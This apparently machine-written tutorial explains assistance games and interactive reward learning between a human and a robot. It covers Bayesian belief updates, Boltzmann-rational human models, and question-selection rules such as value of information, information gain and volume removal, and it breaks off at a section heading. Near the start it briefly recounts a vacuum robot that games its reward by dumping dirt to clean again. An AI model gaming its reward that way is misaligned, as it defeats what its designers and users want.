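# Interactive reward learning as a shared-reward game between a human and a robot that asks questions

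## What is the game, and what does it mean to share a reward?

Interactive reward learning is the problem of building a machine that learns what a person wants while working for them, partly by watching and partly by asking. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence often model the problem as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, though only the human knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this game its standard definition and its first common name. Later work mostly calls it an assistance game. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell kept the older name for the simplest case, with one human, one robot and one unchanging goal.

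The model is designed to address a practical problem, that people are bad at writing down what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues retell a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, repeatedly. Better planning software would not fix this, because the robot is already maximizing the reward its designer chose. In an assistance game, the robot starts out uncertain about the reward and never receives a finished version from the designer. Learning more about the reward is useful to the robot exactly to the extent that it helps the human.

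### Rewards, beliefs and noisy answers

Suppose a robot can make its owner coffee or tea but does not know which she wants. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, such as 1 for serving the right drink and 0 for serving the wrong one. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every situation.

If the robot knew that its owner wanted tea, its problem would be a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of choosing actions over time. It has sets of states and actions, a reward function, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. It also has a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, which computers do efficiently.

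The robot does not know what its owner wants, so part of the state is hidden and the problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden possibilities. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the latest observation, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts at 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea, then sees its owner reach for the teapot. To update its belief, it needs to know how often she would do that if she wanted tea and how often if she wanted coffee. Those likelihoods are the *human model*, without which the robot cannot learn anything from what she does.

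*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the older technique for getting from behaviour to reward. A planner takes a reward function and produces behaviour; inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Since people make mistakes, most Bayesian versions use a human model that allows for them. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, states the usual one:

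$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta)\big)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the *reward parameter*, the hidden quantity that determines the true reward function (coffee-lover or tea-lover, in the kitchen example). $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including both the immediate reward and later rewards. The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the human is. At $\beta = 0$ she picks actions at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best one. A human who chooses this way is called *Boltzmann-rational*.

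The same formula covers the simplest kind of question, a choice between two options $A$ and $B$. With only two terms in the sum, the probability that she picks $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-\beta(R(A)-R(B))})$, so only the difference in reward matters. If the robot asks "coffee or tea?" and assumes $\beta = 2$, it expects the owner to name the drink she wants about 88% of the time. If she says "tea", the robot's belief in tea goes from 0.3 to 0.76. The size of this change depends on the $\beta$ the designer picked. With $\beta = 0$, the belief would have stayed at 0.3, and with a very large $\beta$ it would have risen to nearly 1.

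*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects several justifications for this formula. One is that it is an instance of Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Another treats it as a model of an agent who must spend energy to find out which choice is best. Alternatives include the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which a person's utilities are randomly perturbed and she picks the option with the highest result. A drawback of the fixed odds is that near-duplicate options distort the prediction. If the robot offers coffee in a red mug, coffee in a blue mug, or tea, the formula lowers a tea-drinker's chance of picking tea from 88% to 79%, merely because coffee appears twice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, avoid this problem in a block-building task by counting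 equivalent placements of a block as one action.

### The game, element by element

Formally, an assistance game is a Markov decision process with a second player and a hidden reward parameter. In the definition of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues it consists of:

- $S$, a set of world states, which both players see (what is on the counter, whether the kettle is hot);
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot, which may be quite different;
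- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the current one and both actions;
- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which is true and stays fixed throughout;
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, a single reward function for both players;
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know (the *common prior*);
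- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

Before play begins, chance draws a starting state and a reward parameter $\theta$ from $P_0$. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. In each round, both players look at the current state and choose an action. Both receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, each sees what the other did, and chance draws the next state. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a turn-taking version in which the human moves first and the robot sees her move before choosing its own.

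The robot earns this reward without observing it. Its policy takes only past states and actions as input. If the robot could see the reward after serving one cup of coffee, it would have little left to learn in this kitchen. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a repeated game in which the assistant sees the reward after each round, but the human's preference may change before the next one.

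Each pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, earns an expected discounted sum of rewards. Both players receive the same payoff, so they rank the pairs the same way. If one player's policy is fixed, the other player's *best response* is the policy that earns the most when paired with it.

We can add questions to the game without changing its definition by making some of the robot's actions *queries*, such as asking "coffee or tea?", and some of the human's actions answers. A query doesn't change the drinks, but it may slightly reduce the reward because it interrupts her breakfast. The state records which question is open. When she answers, the robot updates its belief by the same rule it would use if she had reached for the teapot. The robot's inference from either action depends on the human model.

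In a pure question-and-answer game, the human only answers. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) calls an assistance game "communicative" if the human's choice of action has no effect on how the world changes, so her actions matter only through what the robot learns from them. The paper studies an extreme case, where the robot can learn nothing about the reward until a later time, when the human tells it the reward in full. The reward parameter can also be much richer than a choice of drink. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that for a coding assistant it could be the set of tests the finished program has to pass.

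### The same reward, but not the same desires

A robot that shares a human's reward aims to get the human what they want, rather than wanting the same thing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with coffee. People's morning behaviour often shows that they want coffee, and a robot can infer this by inverse reinforcement learning, but nobody wants a robot that desires coffee. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches a person's morning routine, infers a reward function and naively adopts it. This robot will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. A robot playing the assistance game has the coffee ready while the person is still washing their face.

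In the game, both players receive a reward of 1 when *the owner* has the right drink. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. Sharing a reward therefore means that both players get the same score, and the robot needs no tastes of its own.

This scoring rule also makes a separate bonus for learning unnecessary. A better-informed robot earns more reward for both players, so the robot has a reason to learn about $\theta$ and the human has a reason to teach it, even if teaching lowers her immediate reward.

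Economists have studied a similar-looking situation for decades as the *principal–agent problem*. An employer (the principal) wants profit, an employee (the agent) does the work, and the employer designs pay so that the employee's efforts serve the firm. Employees have desires of their own, so even a perfectly informed employee might prefer to slack off. In the account of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot has no rival interests, and misalignment comes entirely from the gap in information, because designers who could write down the correct reward could program it in. An assistance game therefore addresses misalignment through better communication rather than a better contract.

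A more closely related model is the *hidden-goal* model of Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. There too an assistant watches a person whose goal it cannot see, the two take turns, and the model counts all rewards from the person's point of view. But the person's policy is part of the model, alongside the states and the transition probabilities, so the person is in effect part of the environment. The policy gives the probability of each action for each state and goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense".

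That choice lets the assistant work with a realistic, clumsy person and play a best response. But a person whose policy is fixed in advance cannot adapt to the robot, so the model leaves out her incentive to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player in the game for this reason. The two models coincide when the human's policy is fixed inside an assistance game. The result is a single-agent POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Shah and colleagues, call an *assistance POMDP*.

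### Why a belief is all the robot has to remember

The game looks hard to solve because each player can react to everything the other has done. In a general cooperative game with hidden information, each player has private observations, so each must form beliefs about the other's beliefs. Finding the best pair of policies in such games is complete for the complexity class NEXP, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time.

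Assistance games avoid this because only $\theta$ is hidden. The human learns it at the start, and both players see everything that happens afterward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a single-agent problem, with a construction from control theory. The construction adds an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see except $\theta$. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible $\theta$. In the kitchen, the coordinator might tell the robot to put the kettle on, and tell the human to fetch the beans if she wants coffee and the teapot if she wants tea. The human knows $\theta$, so she takes the action the rule assigns to it. If she fetches the teapot, the coordinator learns that she wants tea.

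The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so the number of hidden states is $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$. Their Theorem 1 states that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same sum of discounted rewards. The proof relies on the robot and the coordinator seeing the same things, so each can simulate the other. The human can also simulate the coordinator and apply its rule to her own $\theta$.

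An optimal policy for a POMDP depends on the past only through the current belief, so the game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. It can forget the history and keep one probability per candidate reward. The human's policy needs the state, her $\theta$ and the robot's belief, which she can work out because she has seen everything the robot has. But as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, how the belief changes after an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done under other goals. The robot can therefore discard the history only if it has interpreted her actions correctly.

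A problem easier than NEXP can still be hard. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems. Fern and colleagues proved that their hidden-goal problem stays PSPACE-complete even when actions have perfectly predictable effects, though they add that the instances in the proof are pathological, because the person's actions reveal practically nothing until it is too late. The coordinator must also choose a robot action and a complete rule for the human in each round, which gives it $|A^R| \cdot |A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ options. If the robot and the human have four actions each, that is 64 options with two candidate goals and over four million with ten.

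Some of this computation is avoidable. Because the human knows the full state, an algorithm can compute her best action for each $\theta$ directly instead of searching over all possible rules. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports that this cut the time to solve a small cooking game with three recipes from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second. With four recipes, the ordinary method ran out of memory.

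Laidlaw and colleagues went much further by giving up exactness. They learned a human model from people's play, held it fixed, and trained a neural network with tree search to respond to it in a Minecraft building task with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In simulation, the assistant built about 27% of the target structure and cut the human model's building actions from 200 to 158. A standard reinforcement learning method built about 7%, even after tuning. However, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm for their repeated game can guarantee more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn, unless RP and NP, two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different, are equal. This computational limit holds even if one central planner chooses both policies, so perfect understanding between the players would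 not remove it.

### Four assumptions that can fail separately

The claim that an assistance-game robot will do what its human wants rests on four assumptions: that the human and the robot have the same reward, that the human knows this reward, that the robot's prior and its model of the human are right, and that the two have coordinated on how to interpret each other. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

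In the game, the human and the robot have the same reward by definition. Designers of a real robot have to engineer this, and no theorem about the game can show that they have succeeded. The claim that misalignment comes entirely from missing information assumes that designers can make a robot pursue "the human's reward, whatever it is". The best-known argument that such a robot would let its owner switch it off makes the same assumption.

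A human can share the robot's reward without knowing what it is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which a person repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results, while the robot sees only the picks. If she has never tasted tea or coffee, for example, her first choice is little evidence of what she likes. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell how realistic it is for the human to observe $\theta$ at the start, and Hadfield-Menell said it depends on what $\theta$ stands for. If it is something deep, like a person's overall welfare, it may well stay fixed, but she can hardly be said to observe it. She probably does know something closer to how she feels today, but that changes.

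Filan observed in the same conversation that a learner can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a reward that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the owner wants hot chocolate and $\Theta$ contains only coffee and tea, no answer she gives will lead the robot to hot chocolate. Hadfield-Menell thinks that many real failures come from a feature missing from the set of possible rewards, as when a social network can measure how much people engage with it but not how much they regret it. The human model can also be wrong, even with a perfect prior. In the kitchen, a bad guess at $\beta$ was enough to make the robot ignore a clear answer or trust a careless one.

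Coordination is the least obvious of the four. Suppose the owner never speaks in the morning, but points her mug's handle left or right to show whether she wants coffee or tea. Left can mean either drink, as long as she and the robot use the same code. If they use different codes, she gets the wrong drink every day, even though they share a reward, she knows what she wants, and the robot's prior is correct. Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis that it is easy to construct games with several optimal pairs of policies in which the robot interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways. The coordinator in Theorem 1 hides this problem because it gives both players their policies before the game begins. The 2016 paper acknowledges that nobody can program the human like that.

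Two players can sometimes develop a shared code by trial and error. In the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human plans for both players and acts on her half of the plan, while the assistant learns from the rewards how best to respond. Their analysis divides the loss into the part due to the human's planning and the part due to the assistant having to adapt whenever her plan changes. She should therefore change her plan rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does. Over $T$ rounds, the players' total shortfall against the 63% benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If they start with a shared table that translates sequences of her actions into assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$.

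## Which question should the robot ask, and when is asking worth the cost?

Even if all four assumptions hold, so that the robot can interpret any answer correctly, it still has to decide whether to ask a question and which one. Every question takes some of the owner's time, and answering questions about everything would take her longer than making the tea herself. Researchers mostly measure a question's worth in one of two ways. The *value of information* is the extra reward the robot can expect from acting after the answer instead of acting now. The *information gain* is how much the robot can expect the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward parameter, measured in bits. The two often rise and fall together, but a robot that uses one will sometimes ask a question that a robot using the other would skip.

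### Two ways to price a question

The value of information was in use before assistance games had a name, in a field called *preference elicitation*. This field studies how software that makes decisions for someone should find out what she wants. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, describes a system with a set of possible decisions, a belief about the user's preferences and a list of questions, each with a cost. If the system acts now, it takes the decision $d$ with the highest expected reward under its current belief. If it asks question $x$ and hears answer $y$, it updates its belief first and then takes the best decision. The net gain from asking is

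$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_d\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(d;\theta)\mid y\big]\Big] \;-\; \max_d\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(d;\theta)\big] \;-\; c(x).$$

The first term is the expected best reward after the answer, the second is the best expected reward now, and $c(x)$ is the cost of the question. The value of information, which is the first term minus the second, is never negative because the robot can always ignore the answer.

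Suppose the kitchen robot believes that its owner wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. As before, the right drink earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot asks which drink she wants, her answer is correct with probability $q \geq 1/2$. If it doesn't ask, it should serve tea, for an expected reward of 0.6.

If the robot asks and she says "coffee", its belief in coffee becomes $0.4q/(0.4q+0.6(1-q))$, which exceeds one half only when $q>0.6$. In that case the robot serves whatever she names and is right with probability $q$, so the value of information is $q-0.6$, and asking is worthwhile only if this exceeds the cost. At $q=0.9$ the value is 0.30. At $q=0.55$, hearing "coffee" raises the robot's belief in coffee from 0.40 to only 0.45. It serves tea whatever she says, so the value of information is zero and even a quick question wastes her time.

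Information gain uses *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. For an answer with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The information gain of a question is

$$I(x) = H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid x, \theta)\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the answer under the robot's current belief. The second is the entropy that would remain if the robot knew the reward, and it comes entirely from human error. The difference equals the expected fall in the entropy of the robot's belief about $\theta$. A question with two possible answers can therefore yield at most one bit.

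At $q=0.9$, the robot expects to hear "tea" with probability 0.58, so the answer has an entropy of 0.98 bits. If the robot knew her taste, 0.47 bits would remain because she sometimes misspeaks, so the information gain is about 0.51 bits. At $q=0.55$, the gain is about 0.007 bits, which is positive even though the value of information is zero.

The gap between how much information an answer gives and how useful it is can be much wider. Suppose the robot has no idea which of two coffee brands the owner prefers, and the shop has stopped selling one of them. A reliable answer would give the robot a full bit of information but wouldn't change what it does. If there is a 1% chance that milk makes her ill, asking about it gives at most 0.08 bits, but the answer could prevent serious harm.

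Information gain is easier to compute than the value of information because it needs only the robot's belief and the human model. To compute the value of information, the robot must also work out its best decision after every possible answer, which for a robot arm means solving a motion-planning problem each time. Information gain also makes sense when the robot will use the learned reward later, for decisions nobody has listed yet. However, the value of information is measured in units of reward, which a designer can compare directly with the burden of an interruption. With information gain, the designer must decide how many bits justify taking a minute of the person's time.

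### Why an even split can make a bad question

In much of the work on choosing which questions a robot should ask, the robot asks a person to compare two *trajectories*. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one way of overtaking a lorry. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons because people often find it hard to demonstrate a good trajectory with a many-jointed arm, or to give a trajectory a numerical score. The reward in this work is usually a weighted sum of *features*, such as speed or distance from other cars, and the reward parameter $\theta$ is the list of weights.

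Sadigh and colleagues select questions by *volume removal*. Each answer makes some sets of weights implausible, and the robot asks the question it expects to eliminate the largest volume of them. In a driving simulation, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that volume removal can give a useless question the highest possible score. Volume removal maximises $1-\sum_y P(y \mid x)^2$, where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the robot assigns to answer $y$ when it asks question $x$. With two options, the score is highest when the robot considers both answers equally likely. A question that divides the plausible rewards evenly achieves this, but so does showing the human the same trajectory twice. She then picks at random, and the robot learns nothing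 about her reward.

In the kitchen, volume removal ranks the questions backwards:

| Question | Value of information | Information gain | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee or tea?", $q=0.9$ | 0.30 | 0.51 bits | 0.487 |
| "Coffee or tea?", $q=0.55$ | 0 | 0.007 bits | 0.4998 |
| A choice between two identical cups of tea | 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 |

Volume removal had still worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation problem. Search algorithms tend to get stuck at questions that score higher than similar ones but not highest overall, and these are often more useful than the highest-scoring question.

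Questions with nearly identical options are also hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast a human wants it to move, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be her favourite. If she prefers whichever option is closer to her favourite, asking her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but she can hardly tell the two speeds apart. A choice between 2 and 8 splits the range at the same point and is far easier to answer.

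Their remedy is to select questions by information gain. The first term of the formula favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict, and the second penalises questions the human would find hard. Two identical trajectories score 1 bit on both terms, so their information gain is zero, the lowest possible. The designer need not add a separate bonus for easy questions. The robot does need a model that correctly predicts which questions the human finds hard, and a wrong guess about $q$ would mislead it here as elsewhere.

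Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and an arm reaching past obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random reward parameters and simulated the human's answers. In all four, the robot learned the parameters from fewer questions with information gain than with volume removal. Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal, because identical options no longer got the top score, but it still required more questions than information gain.

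The simulated humans followed the same formula that the robot assumed, so the tests with real people are more informative. Fifteen participants worked with the car and the tossing robot, and twelve with a real Fetch arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. For the car and the tossing robot, participants also watched the behaviour learned under each rule and significantly preferred the behaviour learned from information gain. The researchers skipped this comparison on the Fetch arm because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

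### Learning only what changes behaviour

A robot that chooses questions by information gain tries to learn every part of $\theta$. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, call this wasteful, because different parameters can describe the same reward and different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. If the kitchen robot only has to choose between tea and coffee, it needs to know which one the owner prefers, but not by how much. Boutilier had made a similar point about decision software, which can safely ignore a user's preferences about outcomes that cannot happen.

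Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function $f(R_\theta, R_{\theta'})$ that measures how alike two rewards are for the purpose at hand. The robot imagines each possible answer, updates its belief, draws two reward parameters at random from the result and checks how alike they are. It asks the question for which the expected similarity is highest:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta' \mid y}\big[f(R_\theta, R_{\theta'})\big].$$

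Once every plausible reward is equivalent under $f$, more questions bring no benefit, even if the robot is still unsure about some weights. Ordinary information gain is a special case where $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief assigns to $\theta$.

The experiments used three versions of $f$. The first scores two rewards as similar if they predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second scores them as similar if they give similar probabilities to a set of trajectories under the Boltzmann-rational model. The third is EPIC, an existing distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. The designer can compute the first two on trajectories from the setting where the robot will work, even if the human answers questions about a different setting.

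All three experiments involved such a move. In an artificial task with 15 features, ten had a different distribution in the new setting. In a simulated feeding task, the robot asked about the movements of one model of arm and then had to learn where a patient wanted the spoon when another model held it. In the third task, which used Reddit comments, the system asked about the quality of writing in a veterinary advice forum and had to predict preferences in a philosophy forum.

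The new rules beat information gain in each experiment, by up to 85%. But the experiments used only simulated users, who all followed the Boltzmann-rational formula and gave correct answers about 95% of the time. The version of $f$ that matched the final test usually did best, though in the Reddit task the answer-prediction version finished ahead on both tests.

If the robot only needs to find the best trajectory, it can use a more specialised rule, *maximum regret*, which Ellis and colleagues credit to Wilde, Kulić and Smith. The robot looks for two plausible rewards whose best trajectories would each do badly under the other reward, and asks the human to choose between those trajectories. Much like value of information, this rule focuses on uncertainty that could lead to a serious mistake. Maximum regret finds good trajectories faster than information gain does, but it requires the robot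 to compute the best trajectory for any reward it considers.

### Questions that inform the human too

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) points out that a person teaching a robot will use its questions to judge what it has learned. In the paper's example, a robot has learned to stack dishes but does not know how high to carry them. To maximise information gain, it might ask the person to choose between a trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The robot would learn the right height from her choice, but she would probably conclude from the second trajectory that it has not learned to stack.

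Habibian and colleagues model the human's inference in much the same way as the robot's. They summarise what the robot has learned as $z^*$, the average features of the trajectories it would choose under its current belief, along with how much each feature varies. They assume that the human looks at the robot's last few questions and expects their features to have similar averages and variation. A feature that differs between the two options suggests that the robot is unsure about it. The robot then maximises

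$$I(x) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*),$$

where $b_H(z^*)$ is the probability that the human would give to the true summary after seeing question $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. As the robot learns, the available information gain shrinks towards zero, so its questions gradually turn into demonstrations of what it knows.

An online survey first tested the assumption that people can tell from a robot's questions which preferences it is unsure about, and the 50 participants judged this correctly. In simulations, 100 artificial users then answered 20 questions each. Questions chosen only for information gain left these users as badly informed about the robot as random questions did. When questions were chosen only to reveal what the robot knew, the robot learned no faster than it did with random ones. The rule that combined both goals taught the robot as well as the first method and informed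 users as well as the second.

Ten people who tested the methods on a real robot arm found the combined rule's questions easier and more revealing than those from information gain alone. Their ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two methods, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with only ten participants.

A second study, with ten new participants, is the most relevant to when asking is worthwhile. Each person taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready, up to a limit of twelve questions. The robot was usually ready after two to four. People stopped after about six questions when the robot used the combined rule, but answered all twelve when it used information gain alone. Although information gain picks the most efficient question at each step, it led to about twice as many questions because people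 could not tell that the robot had finished learning.

Communication can also fail before the robot asks its first question. A robot often starts with a belief learned from human demonstrations, but a person demonstrating a task can't attend to everything at once. She might keep a mug of coffee well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot may then become confident that distance from people hardly matters, and use its first questions to correct that mistake. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot revise its belief before it asks anything.

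Their method sorts the features into three groups. For features the person demonstrated well, the robot keeps what it learned. For relevant features she neglected, which the paper calls *underspecified*, it replaces what it learned with a flat belief. For irrelevant features, which a language model helps identify from a description of the task, it sets the weights close to zero. The robot then selects questions by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues proposed. Because most of the remaining uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, the robot asks about them without any change to the selection rule.

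In simulations of an arm carrying objects near a stove or a laptop, a robot with the revised belief earned on average 13.0% more reward than one using standard information gain after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a case with two neglected features. The robot with the revised belief also did better than one that aimed its questions at the neglected features but kept its original, misleading belief. This suggests that correcting the belief matters more than changing the selection rule. The experiments did not include the rules of Ellis and colleagues or Habibian and colleagues, so they don't show which approach is best overall. The three ideas are largely compatible, since a robot could revise its belief and then apply either of the other rules.

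The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to concentrate on it. The robot then models her answer as depending on that feature alone. Merker and colleagues tested the revised belief and these explanations on twelve people, each of whom tried every combination of old or revised belief with or without explanations. After ten questions, the revised belief and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told the robot which features were underspecified, so the study did not test whether it could identify them from a real person's demonstrations.

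A robot can also keep giving explanations for too long. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward later declined. If a person's answers consider only distance from people, the robot can't learn from them how to balance that distance against the laptop's safety. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but leave the timing to future work. Some participants also noticed this limitation, including one who preferred to balance the features herself. Participants overall showed no significant preference for having explanations.

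### When to stop, and what a greedy robot misses

Bıyık and colleagues have the robot subtract each question's cost from its information gain and stop asking when the result is negative for every question. The cost can reflect difficulty as well as time. In their simulations, it was lower for questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature, on the theory that people find these easier to interpret. The researchers tuned the overall level of cost on 100 simulated users, then tested the rule on 100 others. The robot stopped asking close to the point where the total information minus the total cost was highest.

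This rule and all the selection rules above are *greedy*. The robot evaluates each question as if it were the last one, asks the best, updates its belief and repeats. The main reason for using greedy rules is that finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general. But they can undervalue a question whose main benefit is to show whether another question is needed.

The kitchen example shows this. Suppose $q=0.9$ and the owner has just said "tea", so the robot's belief in tea is 0.93. Assume that her mistakes are independent. If the robot asks again and she says "coffee", the two answers cancel, the belief falls back to 0.6, and the robot still serves tea. Neither answer to one more question can change the drink, so that question has zero value of information and a greedy robot stops asking.

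But if she did say "coffee", a third question would be worth 0.30, as we saw at the start. The robot expects to hear "coffee" about 16% of the time, so a plan to ask again, and then once more only if she says "coffee", is worth about 0.047. The plan takes 1.16 questions on average. If each question subtracts 0.02 from the reward, the plan still gains about 0.02 overall, which the greedy robot misses.

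The same plan shows a gap in the stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that stopping is optimal if and only if the best next question has negative net value. Their proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance, but a real robot can choose them based on earlier answers. Suppose each question costs 0.18 bits. After the owner has said "tea", asking again yields only 0.15 bits, so the robot should stop under the rule. But on average the two-step plan yields 0.23 bits and costs 0.21, so it is worth carrying out. The loss here is small, and the rule may still be good enough in practice, but it is not optimal for a robot that adapts its questions.

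Claims about the quality of greedy questions need similar caution. The 2019 paper argued that a greedy sequence is provably close to the most informative one, using a property of information that holds for a fixed set of questions. According to Ellis and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues later acknowledged that no guarantee is known for greedy information gain. The rule from Ellis and colleagues has a guarantee when $f$ satisfies a stronger, adaptive version of the property, but they concede that the usual objectives in reward learning do not satisfy this version.

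Boutilier constructed a starker example in 2002. It has seven possible outcomes, six of them arranged in a circle. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes in the circle and dislikes the other four, but the system does not know which pair she loves. The system can choose the seventh outcome, which is safe and worth about 0.75 to her, or a gamble that gives each outcome in a neighbouring pair a 50% chance. The gamble on the pair she loves is worth about 0.95.

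At first, each gamble has an expected value of only 0.35, so the safe choice is best. If the system asks whether she loves the second outcome and she says yes, two pairs remain possible. A gamble on either then has an expected value of 0.725, still less than the safe choice's 0.75. If she says no, four pairs remain and the gambles look worse. No single answer can change the decision, so a greedy system that follows value of information asks nothing and takes the safe choice. Yet with reliable answers, three well-chosen questions are always enough to identify the pair and raise the reward by 0.20. With the penalty of 0.02 per question that Boutilier assumed, the total penalty is at most 0.06.

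A robot that greedily maximizes information gain would not stop too early here, because the first question yields 0.92 bits. But it may keep asking questions after the best decision is already clear.

Boutilier treated the whole conversation as a POMDP, in which the hidden state is the user's preferences and the actions are questions and final decisions. The value of a question then includes the value of any questions it might lead to. The system did most of the computation in advance and needed only a few hundredths of a second to pick each question, but in 2002 the advance computation took over three hours for a problem with four outcomes. The approximations were also so loose that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Planning ahead is better in principle, but a poor approximation to the best plan can do worse than a greedy rule.

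*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) kept the greedy approach and used value of information to decide when to interrupt. Its simulated car asks the human to choose between two actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes, only when the value of the best question exceeds a threshold. With 22 participants, the car asked an average of 8.2 questions, compared with 10.3 for a car that asked whenever it was uncertain about the value of its best action. Among the participants who cared most about speed, it deviated from their preferred speed by 8% on average, compared with 15% for the other car.

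Unlike the standard formula, the one printed in the paper finds the best action separately for each possible reward and then averages the results, as if the car already knew which reward was true. On average, an answer cannot change that number, so the printed formula, taken literally, would give every question a value of zero. The car did ask questions, so the software presumably computed something else. In the standard formula, the robot must choose one action based on its whole belief about the reward, and an answer is valuable because it lets the robot choose a better one.

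Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their method is short-sighted in two ways. The car assumes that it will never ask another question, so it underestimates how well it will do. It also values each action as if it will know the true reward from then on, which leads it to overestimate. They argue that the two errors partly cancel, because the car will probably ask a question when it overestimates how well it will know the reward. The method worked well in their experiments, but they leave a theoretical analysis of how the errors interact to future work.

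## What changes when questions are part of the robot's plan?

In most methods for choosing questions, the robot finishes asking, settles on an estimate of the reward, and then plans. A robot can instead treat a question as one more action that it can take before, during or after the physical work. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* and argued for the second.

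### Two designs and an equivalence

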